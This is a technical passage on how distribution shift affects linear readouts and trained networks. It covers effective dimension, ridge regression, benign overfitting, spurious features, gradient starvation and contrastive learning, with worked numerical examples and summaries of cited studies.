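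| Drops the fifth, true weight 2 | 0.08 | 4.04 |

(The lost signal also acts as slight extra noise in training, which changes these numbers only in the third decimal place.)

Keeping direction $i$ costs $\sigma^2\lambda'_i/(n\lambda_i)$ and dropping it costs $w_i^2\lambda'_i$. The target variance appears in both and cancels, so keeping the direction is better exactly when

$$w_i^2\lambda_i > \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

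The size of the shift raises the stakes without changing the right choice. In the example the break-even weight is 1.

This rule requires the true weight, which can differ between two networks with identical spectra. Labelled source data are of limited help, because the estimate of the fifth weight has a standard deviation of 1, the same as the break-even value. The weight of a direction near the boundary therefore cannot be distinguished from zero using these data. Partial least squares still uses the labels, choosing components by their relation to the label as well as their variance. In simulations where means, variances and covariances all shifted, *High-Dimensional Nonsparse Regression under Covariate Shift via Importance-Weighted Partial Least Squares* (2026) reports lower target error at every shift level when the method gave more weight to source examples that resembled the target.

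The example also shows how the two opposed expectations can both be right. Suppose the fifth direction has variance 1 after the shift. The target error is 0.05 if the direction's source variance is also 1, 0.14 if it is 0.1, and 1.04 if it is 0.01. Flattening the source spectrum, which raises its dimension, therefore lowers the error. But removing the direction entirely, which lowers the dimension, also reduces the error, to 0.04, if the true weight is zero. The harmful directions are those that vary enough in the source data for the readout to give them a weight, but too little for it to estimate that weight accurately.

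All of this assumes that the shift doesn't change the true weights. If the $i$-th weight does change, the target error grows by $\lambda'_i$ times the square of the change, however much source data there is.

### Ridge regression and its effective dimension

Dropping a direction is all or nothing. *Ridge regression* shrinks every weight instead, by minimising the average squared error plus a penalty $\tau\sum_i w_i^2$. If the sample covariance is close to the true one, the expected estimate of each weight is

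$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \tau}\, w_i$$

With a penalty of 0.01, a direction of variance 1 keeps 99% of its weight and a direction of variance 0.01 keeps half. Adding up these fractions gives the *ridge effective dimension*, the same expression that Khachaturov and Mullins applied to the Hessian:

$$d(\tau) = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\tau}$$

The five-direction example has a ridge effective dimension of 4.46. Without a shift, label noise contributes at most $\sigma^2 d(\tau)/n$ to the error, so a lower effective dimension means less fitted noise on source data.

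On target data, ridge is a compromise between keeping the fifth direction without a penalty and dropping it. If the other four true weights are 1 and the fifth is 0, the target error is about 0.29 with ridge, 1.04 with the direction kept, and 0.04 with it dropped. If the fifth weight is 2, the errors are about 1.29, 1.04, and 4.04, respectively. The fifth direction counts for only half a dimension in $d(\tau)$, but when its true weight is 0, it causes 0.25 of the 0.29 ridge error.

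Ridge penalizes large weights, and a direction with small variance needs a large weight to have any effect. Ridge is therefore sensitive to the scale of the coordinates, which is why the source spectrum matters. The penalty also protects against unlucky training samples. *High-Dimensional Interpolators Can Be Fragile* (2026) points out that without the penalty, the error depends on the inverse eigenvalues of the sample covariance, so a sample with some tiny eigenvalues can produce an error far above the average. A fixed penalty keeps these terms bounded.

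The approximation for ridge breaks down when the number of directions is not small compared with $n$. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derived a formula for the average error that covers this case. Kernel regression is linear regression on a very large set of features, possibly infinite, which the method uses only through a measure of similarity between inputs. For an ordinary linear readout with shared eigenvectors, their result amounts to

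$$\sum_i \lambda'_i(1-s_i)^2w_i^2 \;+\; \frac{\sum_i (\lambda'_i/\lambda_i)\,s_i^2}{n-\sum_i s_i^2}\left(\sigma^2+\sum_i\lambda_i(1-s_i)^2w_i^2\right)$$

where $s_i = \lambda_i/(\lambda_i+t)$ is the learned fraction of each weight. The first sum is the signal that the readout missed. The second term is the noise it fitted, and the bracket shows that signal missed in training behaves like additional label noise. The number $t$ is an effective penalty that solves

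$$t = \tau + \frac{t\,d(t)}{n}$$

so a limited sample acts like a stronger penalty. If there is no penalty and more examples than directions, then $t = 0$, every $s_i$ is 1, and the expression reduces to the earlier formula with $n - p$ in place of $n$.

Canatar and colleagues used a linear example to study how many directions the training data should cover. The label depended strongly on 40 directions and weakly on another 20. With fewer than 60 examples, training inputs that varied only along the 40 strong directions gave a lower test error than inputs that varied along all 60. With more examples, varying the inputs along all 60 gave the lower error, because a readout trained on only the 40 strong directions could never learn the weights for the other 20. The best number of directions depended on the amount of data, even though the task and the test distribution stayed the same.

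They also showed that a shift can lower the error. Using 1,000 images of handwritten eights and nines, they adjusted how often each image appeared in the test to minimize or maximize the predicted error. The errors of real networks with 2,000 units per layer closely matched the predictions. The derivation relies on the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, and it applies to neural networks only when they are so wide that training barely changes their features.

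### More directions than examples

When directions outnumber examples, a readout can fit every training label exactly, including its noise. Many readouts do so, and the usual choice is the *minimum-norm interpolator*, the one with the smallest weights. Setting $\tau = 0$ in the equation for $t$ gives $d(t) = n$, so the interpolator behaves like ridge regression with a penalty that makes the effective dimension equal the number of examples.

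Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, proved when this fit is harmless without a shift. They split the spectrum into $k$ large eigenvalues and a tail, and took the stable rank and the participation ratio of the tail alone. The split comes at the first point where the tail's stable rank is at least a constant times $n$. If $k$ is well below $n$ and $R$ is the tail's participation ratio, the noise contributes, up to constant factors,

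$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k}{n}+\frac{n}{R}\right)$$

The first term is the usual error from estimating $k$ weights. The second is small if the tail has many more directions than there are examples, because the fitted noise is then spread over so many directions that it barely affects the prediction on a new input. The total variance must also be small compared with $n$ times the largest eigenvalue, or the readout fails to recover the signal. The proof assumes that the coordinates are independent after scaling each to variance 1, and that their distributions are not heavy-tailed.

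In infinitely many dimensions, very few spectra meet these demands. Bartlett and colleagues considered eigenvalues of the form $i^{-\alpha}\ln^{-\beta}(i+1)$ and found that overfitting is benign only if $\alpha$ is exactly 1 and $\beta$ exceeds 1. The idea that a decay exponent of 1 is special for regression comes from this theorem. When the number of directions is finite but grows faster than the sample size, far more spectra qualify, including ones that fall exponentially to a low, flat floor.

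Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, extended the analysis to a shifted target, assuming shared eigenvectors. If the shift multiplies the variance of the $k$ large directions by $a$ and that of the tail by $b$, the noise term becomes roughly

$$\sigma^2\left(a\,\frac{k}{n}+b\,\frac{n}{R}\right)$$

Suppose there are 1,000 examples, the noise variance is 1, and ten large directions each have variance 1. The remaining directions, the tail, have a total variance of 1, spread equally over either ten thousand or a million directions. The shift doubles the variance of each large direction and cuts the tail's variance to a tenth of its original value.

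| Tail directions | Participation ratio of the whole spectrum | Source error | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 12.1 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.1 | 0.011 | 0.020 |

The same shift cuts the error by almost three quarters in the first case and nearly doubles it in the second. The participation ratio of the whole spectrum is the same in both cases because the tail's squared eigenvalues are too small to affect it. Mallinar and colleagues simulated this shift, with the same doubling and tenfold cut, using 60 examples. They found that it went from reducing the error to increasing it as they added tail directions.

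They then fitted linear interpolators to the pixels of a two-class version of CIFAR-10. Blurring the test images lowered their variance and improved accuracy, while adding noise raised the variance in the tail of the spectrum and reduced accuracy. This held even though the blurred and noisy images had different eigenvectors from the originals and no linear rule had generated the labels.

A linear readout fitted to ResNet-50's last layer on all of ImageNet is far from interpolating, because the layer has 2,048 dimensions and the training set has more than a million photographs. The simple formula with $n > p$ is therefore the better guide. A probe trained on a few hundred images from a new hospital would be in the interpolating regime.

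### When the quiet directions become loud

The worst case in the five-direction example was a direction with little source variance and a lot of target variance. *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies a whole tail of such directions. Its theorems require a source with a few dominant directions but allow any target covariance, including one whose eigenvectors differ from the source's.

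One bound implies that ridge regression and interpolation learn as fast under a distribution shift as without one, provided that variance in the high-variance directions does not grow much and the overall size of the target's tail stays comparable to the source's. The source tail must be high-dimensional, but the target's variance can be spread in any way within the tail.

If the shift greatly increases the variance in the tail, ridge regression has a serious problem. Suppose the source has $k$ major directions with variance 1 and about $\sqrt n$ minor directions with variance of about $1/\sqrt n$, all of them have variance 1 in the target, and the minor directions carry no signal. For a penalty $\tau$ well above $1/\sqrt n$, fitting noise along the minor directions adds about $\sigma^2/(n\tau^2)$ to the target error, and shrinking the weights $w_i$ on the major directions adds about $\tau^2\sum_i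 w_i^2$. A larger penalty reduces the first term and increases the second. Their sum is smallest when $\tau$ is about $n^{-1/4}$, where both terms are proportional to $1/\sqrt n$.

Tang and colleagues proved that no ridge penalty makes the error fall faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$ in this case. With *principal component regression*, which fits the readout to the $k$ leading components and ignores the rest, the error falls as $1/n$. With a hundred times as much data, its error falls by a factor of 100, compared with 10 for ridge regression. In their simulation, the error fell as $n^{-0.99}$ for principal component regression and as $n^{-0.48}$ for ridge regression with the best penalty.

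This is good evidence for low dimension under two conditions. The true weights of the minor directions must be zero, as in the favourable row of the five-direction table. The spectrum must also have a clear gap between major and minor directions, since otherwise we cannot use the sample to tell which are which. A power-law spectrum has no such gap. If eigenvalues fall as $1/i$, the difference between the tenth and eleventh is less than 1% of the first eigenvalue, and the guarantee becomes very weak. *Calibrated Principal Component Regression* (2025) softens the hard cut-off to recover some of the lost signal, but its analysis covers only ID error.

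Tripuraneni and colleagues reached a more favourable view of large models by making the opposite assumption about the true weights. They studied random-feature regression, in which the network's hidden layer has fixed random weights and only the readout is trained. The inputs are Gaussian, and the true weights are random with the same average size in every direction, so directions in which the inputs vary little always matter. The theorems describe the limit in which the numbers of input dimensions, hidden units and examples grow in proportion.

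In this model, one shift is *harder* than another if it moves variance towards directions that had less variance in training, without reducing the total variance. When the total stays the same and label noise is not too large, harder shifts always produce a larger error. Many pairs of shifts cannot be ranked this way because they help in some directions and hurt in others. Among networks that interpolate the training data, adding hidden units never increases the target error, and if the total variance is unchanged, it never widens the error gap between a harder and an easier shift.

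Tripuraneni and colleagues also proved that the OOD error of these interpolating networks is an exact linear function of their ID error as the number of hidden units varies. The slope is at least 1 for hard shifts and at most 1 for easy ones. Within such a family, no measure of dimension can predict OOD error better than ID error does, because ID error already determines it exactly. The result covers squared error and networks that differ only in width, so it applies much less broadly than the linear trends in accuracy that Miller and colleagues found.

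They find that with unlimited hidden units and an unchanged total variance, the best ridge penalty does not depend on the shift, which agrees with the break-even rule. The target variance also cancels in the simple ridge approximation, where the best penalty for a single direction is $\sigma^2/(nw_i^2)$.

Knowing the target distribution helps if one wants a guarantee for every possible set of weights. In *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) limited the overall size of the weights and found the estimator with the smallest worst-case error. This estimator is a linear transformation of the best source estimator, and computing it requires both the source and target covariances. The target covariance matters because the worst-case weights are concentrated where the shift makes errors increase the loss most. One can estimate the target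 covariance from unlabelled target data, but not from a source spectrum.

A few labelled target examples can help adapt a readout trained on source data. *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2025) studies a method that starts from an interpolator trained on source data and changes it as little as possible until it also fits the target examples. The adapted interpolator keeps its source weights only in directions that the target examples do not cover. Keeping them always adds some variance, so the method helps only if the source weights are similar enough to the target weights.

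### When the network learns the representation

These theorems mostly fix a representation and compare shifts, whereas studies of effective dimension fix the shift and compare the representations of different networks. In those studies $\lambda'_i$ varies between networks as well as $\lambda_i$, since the same blur may change one network's activations a lot and another's very little. We therefore cannot infer from two networks' source spectra alone how they differ in the ratios that determine the error.

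Training also links the variance along each direction to the true weight on it. A network can fit its training labels better by amplifying the directions that predict them and suppressing the others, so the true weights are unlikely to have the same average size in every direction. This favours dropping low-variance directions as long as the task stays the same, and it makes Tripuraneni and colleagues' assumption of equal average size least realistic for heavily trained layers. The strength of this effect in any given network has to be measured.

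A shift in the inputs can leave the distribution of the representation unchanged. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives an example in which the inputs have at least two independent coordinates, each uniform between 0 and 1. The probability of a positive label rises with the first coordinate, and the shift makes high values of that coordinate more common. If the representation keeps only the second coordinate, the shift changes neither its distribution nor its spectrum. But positive labels become more common, and no readout of this representation can identify which inputs have them. The shift therefore changes the relation between representation and label, which the error formula assumes is constant, even though the relation between input and label stays the same.

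Experiments with trained networks only partly agree with the theory. Mallinar and colleagues trained three-layer networks almost to interpolation on synthetic data. When the inputs had more dimensions than there were examples, helpful and harmful shifts affected the networks much as they affect linear interpolators. When the inputs had fewer dimensions than there were examples, both kinds of shift increased the error, though the "helpful" one increased it less. The width of the hidden layers did not affect this pattern. ResNets, which are widely used in practice, behaved like the networks with fewer input dimensions than examples when they were trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on blurred and noisy images. Blur did not improve on their clean performance, contrary to the theory's prediction.

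Finally, the theorems concern squared error, whereas most robustness studies report accuracy. Suppose the labels are 1 and −1 and the classifier uses the sign of the prediction. For an input labelled 1, a prediction of 3 is correct but has a squared error of 4, while a prediction of −0.1 is wrong but has a squared error of 1.21. A loud direction can therefore multiply the squared error many times without reducing accuracy, if it pushes predictions further onto the correct side.

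## Spurious and nuisance directions

The true weight on a direction determines whether a readout should keep it, and some shifts change that weight. A *signal direction* has the same relation to the label before and after the shift, like the shape of a bird. A *spurious direction* correlates with the label in the training data, but the correlation may not hold after the shift, like the water behind the bird. A *nuisance direction* varies but carries no stable information about the label, like the brightness of the photograph. Eigenvalues do not distinguish between the three, so two networks with identical spectra can respond to the same shift in opposite ways.

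### The same spectrum with opposite results

Suppose there are two equally common classes, labelled 1 and −1. Within each class, all directions vary independently with variance 1. The *strength* of a direction is its squared class mean divided by this variance. One signal direction has strength 1, with class means of 1 and −1, and $k$ spurious directions each have strength 0.25, with class means of 0.5 and −0.5.

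The optimal linear classifier multiplies each coordinate by its class mean, adds up the results and predicts the class from the sign. Now let the spurious means change sign while the classifier keeps its old weights. Each spurious direction used to add 0.25 to the average score of a correct prediction, and now it subtracts 0.25:

$$\text{ID accuracy} = \Phi\left(\sqrt{1+0.25k}\right), \qquad \text{accuracy after reversal} = \Phi\left(\frac{1-0.25k}{\sqrt{1+0.25k}}\right)$$

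Here $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than $x$. The covariance matrix of the two classes combined has one eigenvalue of $2+0.25k$ and $k$ eigenvalues of 1, and the participation ratio is computed from these.

| Added directions | Participation ratio | ID accuracy | Accuracy after the shift, if they are spurious | Accuracy after the shift, if they are signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
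| 0 | 1 | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 2 | 2.45 | 89% | 66% | 89% |
| 4 | 3.77 | 92% | 50% | 92% |
| 8 | 6 | 96% | 28% | 96% |

With four spurious directions, the signal and the reversed directions cancel exactly, so the classifier performs at chance. The last two columns come from identical spectra. Remeasuring the spectrum on the shifted data would not help, because the reversal rotates the leading eigenvector but leaves every eigenvalue unchanged.

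The effective dimension can also change while the accuracies stay fixed. Replacing the eight weak spurious directions with a single one of strength 2 gives the same accuracy, 96% before the shift and 28% after it, but lowers the participation ratio from 6 to 1.47. Replacing them with eight nuisance directions of strength 0 would raise the ratio to 8.3, higher than anything in the table. Accuracy would then be 84% both before and after the shift, as long as the classifier had enough data to learn to give the nuisance directions zero weight.

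*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) derives a similar split for a mixture of Gaussian groups. Worst-group error rises with the classifier's alignment with spurious directions and falls with its alignment with signal directions. Computing either alignment requires knowing which directions are spurious and which carry signal.

### Why classifiers use spurious directions at all

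In the Gaussian example, the signal direction alone gives only 84% accuracy, so training for accuracy favors using any other feature that improves predictions. But networks also rely on backgrounds when the object's shape is enough to determine the label. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) looks for an explanation that holds even in such easy tasks.

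In their simplest task, the label and two features are each 1 or −1. The signal feature always equals the label, and the spurious feature equals it in, say, 90% of the training data. The *max-margin classifier*, which has the smallest weights that give every training point a score of at least 1 on the correct side, ignores the spurious feature completely. Some property of real data must therefore explain why classifiers trained on it use spurious features.

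One cause is what Nagarajan and colleagues call a *geometric skew*. On random features of handwritten digits, they found that separating more images takes larger weights, possibly because larger samples contain more odd cases. Let $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$ be the size of the weights needed to classify every training image by shape, and $\|w_{\min}\|$ the size needed for only the minority whose background disagrees with the label. The minority is small, so $\|w_{\min}\|$ is much smaller. It is then cheaper to use the background for most images and shape for the exceptions. Writing $r$ for $\|w_{\min}\|/\|w_{\text{all}}\|$, they proved that the weight on the spurious feature satisfies

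$$1-2\sqrt r \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac1r-1$$

If $r$ is 0.01, the spurious weight is at least 0.8. Changing the background then lowers the score by at least 1.6, enough to misclassify an image that had a score of 1. If $r$ is 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11 and the same change lowers the score by at most 0.22.

As the correlation approaches 100%, the minority disappears and $r$ goes to zero, so reliance on the background should grow. Results on Waterbirds fit this. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports that, with ordinary training, worst-group accuracy fell from 64.9% when 95% of the training backgrounds matched the bird to 46.4% when all of them did. Average accuracy fell from 90.7% to 74.8%.

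The other cause is a *statistical skew*, which slows training down. In the simple task with 90% agreement, the first gradient step moves the spurious weight 0.8 times as far as the signal weight, because agreeing examples outnumber the others nine to one. Later steps correct this very slowly, since gradients shrink as the classifier fits the examples better. With an exponential loss, the spurious weight settles near $\tfrac12\ln 9 \approx 1.1$ while the signal weight grows like the logarithm of training time. Cutting the ratio between them from 0.2 to 0.1 takes about 245 times as much training. (A ratio of 0.2 is harmless if the spurious feature merely changes sign, but the classifier fails if the feature also becomes more than five times as large.)

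To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of every training image, one with a spurious feature that agreed with the label and one with a spurious feature that disagreed. They then duplicated the agreeing copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates do not change the geometry of the data, so the max-margin classifier stays the same. The networks trained with duplicates were still more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature, on both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

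Linear classifiers do not use the spurious feature in these easy tasks if neither skew is present. That guarantee does not extend to deep networks or harder tasks. Nuisance directions, which do not predict the label, can also reduce accuracy if they become stronger after training. In one experiment, a ResNet's accuracy dropped by about 27% when a line added to one colour channel of every CIFAR-10 image, whatever its class, was made brighter at test time.

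### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

In practice, the spurious feature is often easier to learn than the signal, though neither skew requires this. *Simplicity bias* is the tendency of gradient-based training to rely on the simplest features that fit the labels, even when more complex ones fit equally well. There is no agreed measure of simplicity, but *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) lists several, including the size of the smallest network that can compute a feature and the number of straight segments in the decision boundary it needs.

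In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), models relied almost exclusively on the spurious feature when it was as simple as background brightness or watermark opacity. They often still had perfect training accuracy on the minority groups because they had memorised those examples.

*Gradient starvation* is one proposed mechanism. Suppose two features both predict the label perfectly, but one takes the values 3 and −3 and the other 1 and −1. Under the usual logistic loss, the gradient for each weight is the size of the feature times the probability the classifier assigns to the wrong answer. If both weights start at zero, the large feature's weight grows three times as fast, and its contribution to the score grows nine times as fast. By the time the score reaches 5, the large feature contributes 4.5 and the small one 0.5. The probability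 of the wrong answer has fallen from 0.5 to 0.0067, so the small feature's weight now grows about 75 times more slowly than at the start. If the large feature then reverses, the small feature's contribution is too small to offset it, and the score becomes −4.

The same process affects the representation when the earlier layers also train. The gradient that reaches them is the error multiplied by the readout weights, so it is largest along the directions the readout already uses most. This helps explain why training favours a few strong directions.

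Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, measured how much of a representation's variance each known feature explained. They trained a small network to report two features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The network learned both perfectly, but the easy feature explained far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. The two leading principal components reflected only the easy feature, so an analysis that kept just those components would have missed the hard one.

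The easy feature's share of the variance kept growing long after the network had mastered that feature, especially while the hard one was improving, so a head start did not fully explain it. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Features present in 10% of the data also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of it.

A feature that explains much of the variance in a representation is not always easy to learn. On images of coloured, textured shapes, ordinary convolutional networks represented colour most strongly, but ResNets represented shape most strongly, even though both learned colour fastest. When each image contained three objects, ResNets favoured colour and texture too. We therefore cannot assume that the top eigenvectors of a new network correspond to simple, spurious features.

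Lampinen and colleagues trained the network to output independent features separately, so none of them was spurious. Bombari and Mondelli came closer to measuring the spectrum of a spurious feature. They studied linear regression on inputs with a core part, which determines the label, and a spurious part correlated with it. To measure reliance on the spurious part, they combined it with the core part of an unrelated input, as in placing a truck against a boat's background. They then computed the covariance between the model's output and the label of the input the spurious part came from.

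With more examples than input dimensions and no penalty, the expected reliance on the spurious feature is zero, but a ridge penalty makes it nonzero. Suppose the core and spurious features each have variance 1, their correlation is 0.5, and their true weights are 1 and 0. With plentiful data and a penalty of 1, ridge regression estimates weights of 0.47 and 0.13. The penalty shrinks the core weight, and the correlated spurious feature partly compensates. The same argument applies to very wide networks with random hidden weights, which behave as if they had a ridge penalty even when they have none.

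Bombari and Mondelli then tested the spectrum's effect using CIFAR-10 photographs of boats and trucks. They whitened the backgrounds to varying degrees and recorded the largest background eigenvalue divided by the total background variance, which is the reciprocal of the stable rank. The models relied more on the background when its variance was more concentrated. Flattening the spurious part of the spectrum therefore reduced this reliance, but it also raised the ID test loss because the background had been useful. This is good evidence that the dimension of the spurious part matters, at least for these simple models of pixels. Measuring the whole image would mix the background's dimension with that of the boat or truck.

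### Why the accuracy line can reverse

In the Gaussian table, adding spurious directions raises ID accuracy from 84% to 96% and lowers OOD accuracy from 84% to 28%. This is the opposite of the pattern that Miller and colleagues found across most of their datasets, where OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reported such reversals among models that differed only in training length and random seed, and traced them to the presence of both robust and spurious features. On these datasets, the model with the best ID accuracy can do badly on the shifted data.

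Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, identified a route to reversal through wrong training labels. They divide the coordinates into a signal subspace, which determines the true label, and a nuisance subspace, which is irrelevant to it. The shift adds a random displacement to the nuisance coordinates and leaves the signal alone. Their theorem needs three conditions on the trained linear classifier:

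- **Sensitivity.** The classifier uses $m$ nuisance coordinates, with weights between $\tau$ and $M$ in absolute value.
- **Alignment.** The average displacement opposes those weights. Relative to their total absolute size, it lowers the score by at least $\gamma$.
- **Small margins.** The scores of positively classified points do not exceed $\tau\gamma m$, so the displacement can overturn them.

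If $C$ is the largest of those scores and $\sigma$ bounds the random spread of the displacement in each coordinate, the shift turns a positive prediction negative with probability at least

$$1-\exp\left(-\frac{m\,(\tau\gamma-C/m)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}\right)$$

With 100 nuisance weights of 0.1 and an average displacement of 0.25 against each, the score drops by 2.5 on average. If no score exceeds 1.25 and $\sigma$ is 0.5, at least 95% of the positive predictions flip. With ten such weights, the average drop would be 0.25 and most of the predictions could stay positive. A relaxed version of the theorem requires only that a sizeable fraction of points have small margins.

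Wrong labels make a classifier sensitive to nuisance coordinates. A flipped label cannot be predicted from the signal, so a classifier that fits every training example has to use nuisance coordinates to memorise it. Sanyal and colleagues simulated this with one signal coordinate, 299 nuisance coordinates and 20% wrong labels. As the training set grew, the classifier used more nuisance coordinates, and its in-distribution accuracy rose while its out-of-distribution accuracy fell. With clean labels, both accuracies rose.

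The alignment condition is the hardest to meet. In the simulation, the researchers trained each classifier, then shifted almost every nuisance coordinate in the direction opposite to the sign of the classifier's weight on it. Natural shifts do not adapt to the model, and a shift in a random direction would be nearly perpendicular to the weights. As they turned the shift away from the weights, the relation between ID and OOD accuracy gradually became positive again.

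In their image experiments, the alignment came from a spurious correlation. They trained networks to tell digits below five from the rest, with colour correlated with the label in training but matching it much less often in the test. Across networks, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy when few labels were wrong and fell when many were. They then trained more than 400 networks on satellite images, with 90% of the training examples following a fixed pairing of region and label. Among networks that fitted all the training labels when half were corrupted, higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. The relation was positive with clean labels, and it stayed positive, though weaker, when early stopping or stronger regularisation kept the networks from fitting all the noise. Without the regional correlation, noisy labels left almost no relation between ID and OOD accuracy.

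Corrupting half the labels is severe, but imperfect signals have a similar effect. Qiao and Low (2024) point out in *Understanding Domain Generalization* that missing information in an input can act like label noise. The Gaussian example has no wrong labels, but the signal direction puts 16% of the points on the wrong side, which makes the spurious directions worth using.

Qiao and Low explain the effect of noise by counting the examples that a classifier must memorise. Take 1,000 examples in which the spurious feature matches the true label 99% of the time. With clean labels, a classifier that uses only the signal memorises nothing, and one that uses only the spurious feature memorises the 10 exceptions. If 25% of the labels are flipped at random, the signal classifier has to memorise about 250 examples and the spurious one about 255. The signal's advantage has halved from 10 examples to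 5. In general it is

$$n(1-\gamma_{\text{sp}})(1-2\eta)$$

where $\gamma_{\text{sp}}$ is the fraction of matches and $\eta$ the fraction of flipped labels. Training prefers small weights, so if the signal itself takes larger weights to use than the spurious feature does, a smaller advantage may no longer make up for it.

By this count, more data should help, because the signal's advantage grows with $n$. It did help in Qiao and Low's simulations, but more noisy data hurt OOD accuracy in those of Sanyal and colleagues. The results differ because the two studies tested different shifts. Qiao and Low tested on groups where the spurious correlation fails but the nuisance coordinates behave as before, so memorised examples did relatively little damage. Sanyal and colleagues shifted the coordinates that the classifier had used for memorising.

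On real photographs, flipping 10% of the training labels lowered the worst-group accuracy of models trained in the ordinary way from 86.7% to 61.4% on Waterbirds and from 88.1% to 63.1% on a dataset of celebrity faces. Training used balanced groups in both cases. These results do not show how much of the drop came from greater reliance on spurious features and how much from worse learning in general.

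### When the signal varies more than the shortcut

In the cases so far, the stronger or simpler direction has usually been the one that harms robustness. But the core feature can also have the larger variance. Cows, for example, vary widely in shape, colour and pose, while the grass behind them is fairly uniform. *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* (Xue, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) studies this case by comparing ordinary supervised learning with image-text contrastive learning, the method behind CLIP, which trains a model to match each image with its own caption and not with those of other images.

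In one model, the core feature has class means of 1 and −1 and variance 1. The spurious feature has means of the same size but a tiny variance, and in training it almost always matches the class. If its variance is 0.01, its strength is about 100, compared with 1 for the core feature. A supervised classifier relies heavily on the spurious feature, and the classifier's accuracy is at most two thirds once the correlation disappears.

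Contrastive learning weights the features differently. In the linear version that Xue and colleagues analyse, the similarity between an image and a caption depends on the covariance of the features in training, so a feature with more variance gets more weight. When the model chooses between two class descriptions, the score is approximately

$$2z_{\text{core}} + z_{\text{spu}}$$

For a positive-class image with a misleading background, the average score is 2 − 1 = 1 with a standard deviation of 2, which gives 69% accuracy. With a matching background, the average is 3, which gives 93%. If half the images have misleading backgrounds, overall accuracy is 81%, close to the 85% maximum for any model. The image features have the same covariance matrix for both methods, so the gap comes entirely from how the methods use it.

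The advantage depends on the captions describing how cows differ. If a caption says only "cow", the variation in the core feature no longer counts towards the match, both features get equal weight, and accuracy on misleading images falls to 50%. Xue and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds and simulated captions. More detail about the digit improved OOD accuracy, while more detail about the background shade made little difference. In experiments with real photographs, replacing the captions with class labels also reduced robustness on shifted versions of ImageNet.

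They describe a second benefit, which comes from features shared between classes. Photographs of wolves may have leafless trees in the background, and captions that mention them can teach the model that trees need not be green. The theorem for this case is less practical. If the spurious feature is ten times as large as the core feature and other classes show each feature at a third of its usual size, the theorem guarantees perfect OOD accuracy only with about 1,800 pairs of classes.

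It is uncertain how much this explains about CLIP, because many of the real-image experiments trained only a small network on top of frozen encoders, and earlier work had attributed CLIP's robustness almost entirely to its diverse training images. Still, the example shows that a dominant direction can be the signal, and a low participation ratio would then not be a concern.

### Content that the spectrum does not show

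A recent experiment on text separates the spectrum of a real network from what its representation contains. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, trained RoBERTa-large, a language model for classifying text, to identify which English translation of the Bible a passage came from. They controlled how much the translations overlapped in content:

$$\text{overlap} = 1-\frac{I(C;S)}{H(S)}$$

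Here $H(S)$ is the uncertainty about the translation, and $I(C;S)$ is how much knowing the passage reduces it. At an overlap of 0, each translation has its own set of passages, so the content identifies the translation. At an overlap of 1, every translation covers the same passages, so only the wording helps identify it.

A classifier trained on two translations with no passages in common scored 94.9% on similar data but 55.3%, little better than chance, when the translations shared their passages. A classifier trained on translations of the same passages scored 86.7% on similar data and 87.4% when the translations had no passages in common. Content was therefore a spurious feature, and training on shared passages largely stopped the classifier from depending on it.

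To find out how much content remained, the researchers froze each classifier and trained linear maps to match its representations of the same passage in two translations. They succeeded more than 70% of the time for classifiers trained at zero overlap and less than 10% for those trained at full overlap. The spectrum of the 256-dimensional layer before the output barely moved:

| Overlap in training | Effective rank | Participation ratio | Accuracy when passages are shared |
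|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.24 | 1.06 | 55.3% |
| 0.4 | 1.32 | 1.08 | 75.5% |
| 0.8 | 1.49 | 1.12 | 86.7% |
| 1 | 1.49 | 1.13 | 86.7% |

The leading direction held more than 94% of the variance in every case, probably because a two-way decision needs only one direction. Most of the information that identified individual passages must therefore have been in the remaining few percent, where it had almost no effect on either measure. The linear maps could amplify those low-variance directions.

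Effective rank rises slightly as the classifiers become more robust, but the overlap in the training data drives both changes, so a line fitted through these models would not establish the spectrum as a predictor of robustness. A difference of 0.25 in effective rank also doesn't show whether the representation has lost its content or only rearranged it. Liu and colleagues use the spectrum as a coarse check on geometry and the matching test to measure content.

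## Class compression and transfer to new classes

The classifiers trained on Bible translations kept almost all the variance in their representations in one direction, which is all a two-way decision needs. Training on labels pushes most networks towards this kind of compression, which may greatly reduce their accuracy when someone reuses them for other classes.

### How training shrinks a class

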